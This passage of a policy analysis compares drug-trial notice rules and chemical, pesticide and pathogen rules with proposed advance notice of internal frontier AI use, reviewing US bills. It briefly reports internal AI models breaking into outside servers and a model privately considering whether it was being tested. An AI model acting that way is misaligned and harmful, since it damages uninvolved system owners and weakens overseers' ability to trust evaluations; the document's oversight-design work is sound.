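Carpenter and Ezell say the investigational new drug application (IND) helps make drug testing visible, although they wrongly call it an "approved status". So approval works for drugs partly because a rule requires notice earlier in the process. It would be odd to reject a notice rule for AI because AI lacks visibility, since notice helps create that visibility.

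The hardest condition to meet for AI is catching a company that doesn't file. With drugs, an insurer won't normally pay for one that isn't on its list, and a trial involves hospitals, doctors and patients. Internal use of a finished model involves only the company's staff and computers, and probably leaves fewer traces outside the company than training the model did. A notice rule would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers, records and penalties.

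### When does internal use begin?

A drug trial has a clear starting point in the first dose, but internal use of a model may start with three engineers trying out a half-trained copy and grow from there. Kwon and Casper describe systems that companies fine-tune, copy and connect to other systems without any natural checkpoint. A company can't file 30 days before internal use begins if it can't tell when that will be.

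Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best answer to this objection. Until the 24-hour review was over, the company kept the model out of the internal tools in which it could act on its own. The model's system card has a section on the "alignment assessment before internal deployment". Somebody had to give staff access, and that happened on a particular day. This is only one model at one company, though, and a developer that gives access to one team at a time would find it harder to choose which date counts as the start of deployment.

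The drug rule is also clear partly because of a legal choice. A single dose is enough to trigger Part 312. If the rule had exempted trials with fewer than ten people, sponsors would have argued about how to count participants. An AI rule could use an equally simple trigger, even if it covered some harmless uses.

One option is to require a filing before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before large training runs, whose start is easy to identify because they are long, expensive and carefully planned. Over time, the government might ask for a risk assessment or even require approval, as regulators already do for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. But an IND contains results, and a company that hasn't trained its model can only predict what the model will be able to do,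 so an early filing would contain forecasts, security measures and testing plans instead.

### A product that changes

The AI Now study contrasts AI systems with drugs, calling a drug "a fixed object". *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants often compared medical AI to drug development. The paper accepts the comparison as a rough guide but warns that an AI system can change through updates, retraining, new data or adjustments for a particular clinic.

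Regulators learn about risk by adding up cases. If 500 people take drug K, researchers can pool their liver tests because everyone took the same molecule. Suppose a developer's model works for 500 hours without a serious error, but after 250 hours the developer retrains it and lets it browse the web. The first 250 hours are then little evidence of what the model might do online. Carpenter and Ezell argue more generally that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients only because both the product and the experiences are similar enough.

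A drug in trials is less fixed than one on the pharmacy shelf, because the sponsor changes the dose, the manufacturing process and the kind of patient. The investigational new drug application (IND) accommodates this by covering both the drug and the plan for using it, and the sponsor must file changes that significantly affect safety. By the same logic, an AI filing would describe the model together with its tools and permissions.

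The main difference is speed. A drug sponsor might amend its protocol a few times a year, while an AI developer might alter an internal system every day, and no regulator could keep up with daily filings. Such frequent changes are a bigger problem for approval than for notice. If a developer rebuilds a system after a regulator has approved it, the approval may give people false confidence. A regulator with an outdated notice still knows that the system exists and whom to call.

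### People who never agreed to the risk

Volunteers in a drug trial have read about the risks and can leave, but the owner of a server that an internal model breaks into has not consented and may not know that the model exists. AI Now draws a related distinction between the "users" of an AI system and its "subjects", the people others use it on.

It isn't clear whether this supports or weakens the comparison. A sceptic could say it weakens it, because drug law singles out trials for deliberately putting particular people at risk. On this view, a company that uses a model to write code isn't experimenting on anyone. It is like most businesses, which create some risk for strangers and answer for it in court if something goes wrong.

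On balance, though, the absence of consent strengthens the case for notice. Consent is one of several protections for a trial volunteer, and when it is missing, the others need to be stronger. Drug law already sets stricter rules for emergency research without consent. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for notice when the victims don't realise what has happened, as was true of the first two companies that Anthropic contacted.

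The same difference also weakens the comparison with Phase 1 trials, which limit harm by limiting enrolment. If 24 people take drug K, it can directly injure at most 24 people. Limiting a model to 24 employees sets no such ceiling, and one of Anthropic's internal models scanned about 9,000 targets in a single incident. Carpenter and Ezell describe AI risks as potentially "transmissible", more like an infection than a side effect. Starting with few users therefore protects outsiders only if the company also restricts what the model can reach.

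### Tests that may not measure the danger

Before a drug's first trial, toxicologists have a good idea which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is.

People understand few AI risks this well. In some cases, experts can list what might go wrong but can't assign probabilities, a situation the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. In others, they can't even complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell also warn about the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. For example, official stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

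A further difficulty is that a model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a rat's liver responds to a dose in the same way whether or not the rat is in a study. According to jc-aiwiki's notes, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. So good results from such tests are weaker evidence of how the model will behave at work.

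These are strong objections to letting a regulator certify a model as safe, but they count for less against requiring notice. The FDA introduced the IND just after thalidomide had shown how much animal tests could miss. Carpenter and Ezell describe drug regulation as the product of most of a century of learning, which started in 1906, when regulators had no veto over ordinary drugs. In his essay, Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make it easier to try a rule and learn from it. However, Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that an early disaster could be hard to recover from.

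A clinical hold is harder to transfer to AI, because the regulator needs a reason to impose it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the federal government has already kept AI models off the market and then let them return, without anyone knowing what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. That fairly describes a veto without standards. But the FDA can also impose a hold because the sponsor hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. An AI regulator could notice that a developer had failed to describe a model's permissions or how it is monitored, even with no settled way to measure the danger.

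The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits specific applications but fits general-purpose models badly, because nobody can foresee all their uses and therefore all their harms. The study's chapter *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that measuring whether AI works is more complicated than measuring whether a drug does. Neither point is much of an objection to notice of internal use. The FDA doesn't ask a sponsor to show that a drug works before Phase 1. And a company can predict what its own staff will do with a model much better than what millions of customers will do, so internal use is in this respect more like a specific application than public release is.

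### The FDA's staff and its power over sales

The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, according to AI Now. The Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the enforcement against AI companies in the United States, had $430 million in 2023, about one seventeenth as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the FDA's budget also covers food, medical devices and much else. An AI regulator would still need people who could read a technical filing within weeks. Close supervision can require a large staff. In banking, American government agencies had more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

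A sponsor also has a strong reason to be honest in its IND, because it will later need the same agency's permission to sell the drug. Carpenter adds that drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents. Even a rich company therefore wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. Companies' conduct after they have permission to sell a drug suggests how much this incentive matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments.

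AI Now wrote in 2024 that AI companies faced no comparable gate to the market. That is less true now that the government has held up launches. The Center for American Progress sees this as licensing, and the Cato Institute says the government may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Their agreement is more persuasive because the two think tanks rarely agree about regulation.

An informal approval process gives developers little incentive to be candid, though. A drug sponsor knows roughly what the FDA wants and can expect a good record to help. An AI developer facing unpublished standards can't tell whether an open account of its internal use would speed up or delay its next release.

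The power to block a release also gives a regulator less influence over internal AI use than over drug development. An unapproved drug earns its maker almost nothing, but a model can be very valuable to a company that never sells it. The regulator still has some influence over a company that wants to sell other models. It would have less over one that kept its best models for itself, so a notice rule would need its own penalties.

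### Chemicals, pesticides and dangerous microbes

The United States also regulates products other than drugs before they are sold. Stix and colleagues focused mainly on the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, but their review also covered research reactors and experimental aircraft.

The strictest of these rules covers dangerous biological agents, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory needs a certificate from the federal health department before it may possess one. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General carries out a security assessment. This rule fits the risk of theft better than the IND does, because the duty begins when the laboratory gets the agent, regardless of how it plans to use it. But the government can list dangerous agents, whereas a new AI model isn't on any list and its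 developer may not find out how dangerous it is until after training.

Pesticide makers generally need an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test an unregistered product. They must submit earlier test results on harm to non-target plants and animals and to the environment. The permit rule is therefore a closer precedent than the IND for handling risks to bystanders, who can't consent to exposure when pesticide drifts from a nearby field.

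The chemical rules are the most interesting comparison because they treat research, limited use and full production differently. Normally a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical for commercial purposes, and the agency has 90 days to review the notice. The rules have exemptions for research and for test marketing, in which a company supplies a limited amount to find out whether customers want the product.

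Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a company may make small quantities of a new chemical solely for research without filing anything with the EPA, if a technically qualified person supervises its use. The company must tell its researchers, and anyone else to whom it supplies the chemical for research, about any health risk it has reason to suspect. The regulations exempt universities and other non-profit researchers separately, so this exemption matters mainly to companies, although Stix and colleagues present it as a rule for non-commercial research.

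Test marketing needs the EPA's agreement. The applicant must show that the test won't create an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must state the maximum quantity it will make, the maximum number of people it will supply and the maximum number who may come into contact with the chemical (FindLaw). It must also state how long the test will last and how it differs from research and full production. According to EPA's *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the agency reviews applications in 45 days, and production for the test can't begin until it grants the exemption. The agency also has 45 days to approve or deny applications under a parallel rule for new microorganisms (eCFR, *EPA review of the TME application*).

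| Rule | What starts the duty | Can the activity begin if the government doesn't respond? | Limits on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND | The first human dose | Yes, after 30 days | Doses and participants in the trial plan |
| Chemical research | Making a new chemical for research | Yes, because there is no filing | Small quantities, with qualified supervision |
| Chemical test marketing | Making a new chemical to test demand | No | Maximum quantity, recipients and people exposed |
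| Pesticide testing | Testing an unregistered pesticide | No | Conditions in the permit |
| Dangerous biological agents | Possession | No | Security and biosafety plans |

Suppose a company invents a paint solvent. Its chemists can work with two kilograms of it without the company notifying the EPA, as long as they are warned about the risks. If the company wants to send 500 kilograms to ten paint factories to gauge their interest, it must tell the EPA about the quantity, the ten factories and the 200 workers who will handle the solvent, then wait for permission. Before ordinary commercial production, it must file the 90-day notice.

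These steps resemble staff testing, partner access and public release of an AI model. But the chemical rules have a serious weakness as a precedent, because they exempt research from filing, and research is one of the most worrying internal uses of AI. Under a direct copy of the chemical exemption, a developer that used a model only to design its successor could claim to be doing research and development, and would then have to warn its own staff but file nothing. Drug law does not have this gap, because research on people triggers the IND requirement, so it is the better guide to when a duty should begin for internal AI use.

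The chemical rules are a better guide to limiting exposure. An IND also describes the size of a trial, but the test marketing rules require a maximum number of people who might come into contact with the product, including those who never chose to use it. An AI developer could similarly state how many staff and automated systems would use a model and which outside systems it could reach. Stix and colleagues recommend part of this, that companies set internal rules on who may use a model and for what, but they leave it to companies to adopt these rules themselves.

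The EPA also checks whether a test is genuine when a company applies for test marketing and files its 90-day notice at the same time, because it suspects the company may be trying to get the full review done in 45 days. If one batch of a chemical serves both research and test marketing, the company must keep records of how much goes to each. An AI company often uses the same model for testing and for real work, so it would need similar records to distinguish the two.

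## How could advance notice of internal AI use be designed?

One draft bill in Congress would have the government test a frontier model before its developer uses it internally. Under the other main federal proposals, a regulator would mostly learn of internal use after it had begun. None of them copies the IND, which combines a filing, a short wait and a regulator's power to stop the work, though most of those parts appear in at least one proposal. A law combining them would have to specify what triggers the filing, what it must contain, how long the company waits, what would justify stopping it and what happens when the model changes.

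### The federal proposals

The strictest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares it with two rival bills. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, could also limit how fast a company's models improve.

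Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. These two bills rely on independent organisations to check the models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues mention testing before internal deployment only for the SAFE AI Act.

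Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. But the report on a particular model would be due only when the company deployed it. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" much as California does, as making a model available to a third party.

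*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts internal use as deployment. Under the blueprint, government examiners would test models and inspect each company's safety practices. Developers would report how far they had automated their AI research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that ARI proposed a framework in October that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

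OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation before public release. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine other matters, including "highly capable internal deployments".

| Proposal | What starts the main duty | Who checks the model | Power to stop it | Would the government hear of a model before internal use? |
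|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Public release | Independent organisations | Release needs approval | Apparently not |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Access for a third party | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, including internal use | Only if a verifier raised the alarm |
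| FRONTIER Act, revised | Apparently release | Independent organisations | Yes | Apparently not |
| ARI blueprint | Internal or external deployment | Government examiners, perhaps later with private ones | Yes, with court review | Probably, but at no fixed time |
| ARI October framework | Using AI to develop new models | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Unlikely, if it covers only current use |
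| OpenAI blueprint | Public release | CAISI and certified private assessors | No | No |

The exception for the July bill is narrow. The largest developers would have to give a private verifier access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who would not learn of ordinary new models this way.

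Under ARI's blueprint, examiners would probably encounter a new model before most employees did. But the blueprint lets each developer specify in its own safety framework when it will notify federal authorities. A federal minimum standard could require notice at first internal use, which would bring the blueprint close to an advance notice rule.

The SAFE AI Act would go well beyond notice by requiring models to pass a government test. Hashim and colleagues note that the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, testing would probably begin around July 2028.

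### What starts the duty

A trigger has to specify which models the rule covers and when the duty begins. The amount of computing power used in training is a fairly good way to decide which models to cover, and both ARI and the July bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations. ARI would cover only companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI would also have the threshold reviewed regularly, because better algorithms let smaller models catch up. But the size of a training run doesn't show when staff start using the model.

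Kwon and Casper describe a choice between functional and mechanical criteria for triggering advance notice. A functional trigger depends on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or whether it runs with weaker safeguards. This targets the risk, but a regulator would largely have to rely on the company's own account. A mechanical trigger depends on something countable. It is easier to check and harder to game, but it will cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

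| Trigger | What a regulator could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Training records and computing bills | Doesn't show when use begins |
| Computing power used to run the model | Data-centre records | A short run can do harm |
| Measured ability | Test results | Someone has to use the model to measure it |
| Number of users | Access logs | One automated system may do the work of hundreds of people |
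| Permissions | Access settings and network logs | The company may be wrong about what the model can reach |
| Kind of work | Mostly the company's own description | Research and ordinary work overlap |

Kwon and Casper's example of a mechanical trigger is a limit on the total computing power a company may spend running a model before it has to comply. The limit would separate cautious testing from heavy use without anyone having to define either. Suppose, for illustration, that a law set it at 10,000 chip-hours. Fifty testers who each kept one chip busy for eight hours a day would reach it in 25 working days, while 2,000 automated agents running continuously on one chip each would reach it in about five hours.

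It would probably have missed the break-ins of 2026, though. The longest run in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems lasted 34 hours. Even on 100 chips, that would be 3,400 chip-hours, about a third of the limit.

A trigger based on permissions looks better suited to those cases, because the models did their damage through the internet, but it can miss cases where a company is honestly mistaken about a model's permissions. Anthropic thought its test machines were offline, so it would have had no reason to file.

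A system's measured abilities are a better reason to require a second filing than a first. Kwon and Casper suggest reassessing a system when tests reveal abilities such as sophisticated deception or advanced skill in biology. They also warn that companies may train models to pass such tests.

The most practical starting event is probably when a covered model first gets access to the company's real work, or when anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model first gets access to it. A company can usually date that from its access records, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. A limit on running time could serve as a backstop if a company keeps testing indefinitely. Early testing would still not be covered, so the rule would separately need to require companies to isolate models during tests and confirm that the isolation works.

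### What the company would send

The filing should be short, since the FDA has complained for more than forty years that drug sponsors send too much. It would need to identify the model, any earlier model it came from, the planned number of users and automated copies, the systems they could reach and any safeguards turned off. It should also name the person who judged the plan safe, as an IND does, and include the test results behind that judgement. Kwon and Casper list underlying test data and methods among possible improvements to California's summaries.

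The developer should also state in the filing how soon someone will read the model's logs. A regulator who had asked about this before Anthropic's January test might have learned that nobody would read them for months.

ARI has useful ideas about describing human oversight. It would make companies report figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of output a person examines. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. The regulator would also check whether human supervisors receive more output than they can properly assess.

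The regulator would need to know how many changes a model makes to judge how thorough human review of them could be. Suppose a model makes 40,000 changes to a company's code in a month with 20 working days. If 20 people review them, each gets 100 changes a day, or about one every five minutes. The company could still truthfully report that a human reviews every change.

### The wait and the power to stop

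OpenAI's blueprint and the July FRONTIER Act each contain half of the IND's mechanism. Under OpenAI's plan, a company would wait for CAISI to evaluate a model before releasing it publicly. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty, much as a drug trial can start if the FDA hasn't objected in time. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The July bill has no waiting period, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A rule based on the IND would combine the waiting period with the power to stop a model, and apply both before internal use.

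The July bill sets a demanding standard for stopping a model. The Secretary would need a written finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A provisional order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days without renewal.

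ARI's emergency orders would also take effect at once, but they would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Both designs put the burden of proof on the government, which seems right when it wants to halt something already running. They would work badly for a new filing, because a company could make itself hard to stop by submitting very little information. An AI regulator would therefore need something like the FDA's power to hold an incomplete filing, limited to a published list of required items so that officials couldn't block a filing they disliked by calling it incomplete.

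ARI would go further by requiring a developer that disagreed with the government about whether a safeguard was adequate to halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. That would protect the public if the government was right, but it would also let officials stop a model for as long as they kept the dispute open.

### When the model changes

The July bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Since the bill defines deployment as giving a third party access, letting an internal model launch its own training runs apparently wouldn't qualify, even though it could be far more dangerous than a new feature for customers.

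The EU's Code of Practice does better on this point. Kwon and Casper explain that it lists access to additional tools and more computing power at run time as changes that can require an updated Model Report. But the company decides whether a change materially undermines its earlier case for safety, and it may judge each small change separately.

A regulator could account for gradual improvement by comparing each new version of a model with the version in the last filing instead of the previous version. Suppose the law requires a new filing when a model's score on an agreed test rises by 5 percent, and the score rises by 2 percent a week. No single week's change reaches 5 percent, yet after ten weeks the score is 22 percent higher. If the law counts from the last filing, the company has to file in the third week, when the total increase reaches 6 percent.

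New permissions are easier to define. A company could have to file before it gave a model access to the internet, to the training of other models or to the software that monitors it. Most such changes could take effect on the day of filing, as a new trial can begin under an existing IND. Another waiting period would make sense only for the biggest steps, such as letting the model train its successor without human review. If a company had to change a model immediately to prevent harm, it could make the change and report it afterwards, as a drug sponsor can.

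One filing could cover all the variants of a model that different teams make for their own purposes, if it set limits on what any variant may reach.

### Later reports

ARI based its quarterly and four-day reports on those that American public companies file with the securities regulator. These reports would show how internal use was developing, but developers would also have to report accidents. The July bill would cover any loss of control over a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, without California's condition that someone be killed or injured. OpenAI's blueprint refers to incidents "involving deployed models". If that means released models, it would leave out the internal research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed seven weeks after publishing the blueprint.

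Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers a problem, so it should also have to search its logs at fixed intervals, perhaps monthly, and keep them for inspection. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies continuously record incidents, test results and changes to the system, and give the regulator periodic access. They acknowledge that this would need officials or auditors who can interpret the records.

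### Secrecy and penalties

Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep the filings on automated research confidential and exempt them from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, along with periodic government reports combining the companies' figures. This would be more open than the IND system, in which the public may never learn that a filing exists.

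Under the July bill, breaking the reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Kwon and Casper list other options, including fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system. Regulators could also bar a company from releasing models until it complied with the rules on internal use.

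Heavy penalties can discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. ARI would protect developers that correct errors in good faith, and would never penalise them merely for a truthful disclosure. That protection matters because Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that feared a fine for each discovery might search less thoroughly. Kwon and Casper think whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of information about deliberate violations.

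### One model under four rules

A hypothetical company finishes training a model, M, and a small team starts testing it on 11 January 2027. On 1 February the company is ready to give 400 engineers access to M and connect it to the system that runs experiments. It plans to release M to the public on 17 May, without giving partners access first. With no restrictions, M would be in wide internal use for 105 days before release, counting from 1 February.

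In this example, quarterly summaries are due on the last day of each quarter and must mention every model in internal use, which California's law doesn't clearly require. The 30-day rule appears twice because the result depends on when the company files.

| Rule | Regulator first learns of M | Internal use begins | Warning or delay | Days of internal use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release | 17 May | 1 February | 105 days after use begins | 0 |
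| Quarterly summary | 31 March | 1 February | 58 days after use begins | 0 |
| Notice without a wait | 1 February | 1 February | Same day | 0 |
| Notice with a 30-day wait, filed when M is ready | 1 February | 3 March | 30 days before use begins | 30 |
| Notice with a 30-day wait, filed when testing starts | 11 January | 10 February | 30 days before use begins | 9 |

The quarterly figure depends on when internal use happens to begin. If internal use had begun on 1 April, just after a summary, the regulator would not have learned of M until 90 days later.

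With a waiting period, the cost in lost time is:

Days lost = length of the wait − days between filing and readiness

If the result is negative, the company loses nothing. The team tests M for 21 days, so a 14-day wait would cause no delay if the company filed when testing started. But an early filing would contain few test results, and the company would have to send the rest as they came in. The regulator would then have less than two weeks with the most useful information.

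Copying the 30-day wait from drug law would also make the AI rule much more burdensome than the original. If the release date stayed the same, M would lose more than a quarter of its internal use before release, whereas the wait takes up about 1 percent of a drug's clinical development.

Suppose that M breaks into a web-hosting firm's server while working on a task on 22 February, and the firm reports the intrusion to the government. Under the release rule, no official would know that M exists, and under the quarterly rule, none would find out for another 37 days. If the company had to file a notice, officials would have a list of the models in internal use, a description of what each can reach and someone to call.

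If the company filed on 1 February under the 30-day rule, M wouldn't be in use on 22 February. M could still do the same thing in March unless someone found the weakness during the wait. The extra protection from a wait depends on how good the reviewers are, whereas officials could use the contact list even if nobody had studied the filing closely.

If the July bill's ordinary maximum fine applied to a missed notice, hiding M for the 105 days until release would cost up to $105 million for a single violation. Under the bill, a heavy-spending developer can count as "very large" if its three-year revenue exceeds $5 billion, and the fine would be about 2 percent of that threshold. A company might risk the fine if 105 days of secret work were worth more, so a fine scaled to revenue would probably be a better deterrent.

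### Delay to defensive and safety work

A wait would delay beneficial uses as well as dangerous ones. If a 30-day wait before internal use had pushed back the whole schedule for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners would have started fixing their software with it on 7 May 2026 instead of 7 April. Anyone with a similar model would have had an extra month to attack them. Safety researchers would lose time too, because some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when a model is doing real work.

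An exemption for defensive work would be hard to enforce, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. It would be safer to limit what the model can reach. During the wait, a company could let its security and safety teams use the model on systems the company controls, with the model cut off from everything else. The regulator could also clear a filing early, as the FDA can. Neither measure would fully offset the disadvantage to a company whose foreign rivals don't have to wait at all. That disadvantage is a good reason to shorten or drop the wait, but it hardly justifies dropping the notice requirement, since notice alone doesn't delay use.

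### Leaks of secrets

A spy or rival who obtained the filings from every leading developer would learn which models exist and what they can do. The regulator could reduce the damage from a leak by asking only for what it needs, which doesn't include a model's weights or the details of how a company trained it. It could inspect the most sensitive test results at the company's offices. Kwon and Casper say a fuller reporting system would need secure facilities and expert staff, and they point to banking, nuclear power and medicine as fields where regulators already handle confidential information.

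Companies may also worry about who in government reads the filings. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A law could name the officials who may see a filing, make them log each time they open one and forbid them to use it for other purposes. Those rules would help only if the agency was independent enough to enforce them.

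### Too few experts

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". These include evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute fears that Congress would override state laws before building the federal system, leaving a period with neither. ARI agrees that there is no healthy market in private verification, and wants the government to do all the examining at first.

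Demand for outside experts is already rising. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI hire quickly at competitive pay and bring in researchers temporarily.

Reading notices would take far fewer people than testing models. If ten companies each filed for four new models a year, the regulator would get 40 filings, or fewer than one a week. The FDA's main drug centre gets nearly 2,000 new INDs a year. Monthly updates on all 40 models would add 480 shorter documents a year, which a small team could probably manage. A compulsory wait would need more staff, because it would delay companies whether or not anyone read the file. Congress could begin with notice alone and add a wait once the agency had shown it could use the time to review filings.

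### Relabelling use as research

A company could avoid filing by saying its model was still being tested. Kwon and Casper accept that research and use overlap, because a model that helps build its successor is doing useful work and is also part of research. A broad research exemption would have the same weakness as the one in the chemical rules, while a very narrow one could burden harmless experiments.

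An AI rule could cover research, as the IND does, and exempt only closed tests whose results the company uses to learn about the model. If 400 engineers "evaluate" M by giving it their ordinary assignments, and the company keeps the code M writes, the company is already using M for its work. An inspector could check whether M's code ended up in a product, the company's own systems or the training of another model. The company would have to keep records of where the code went, as most software teams already do.
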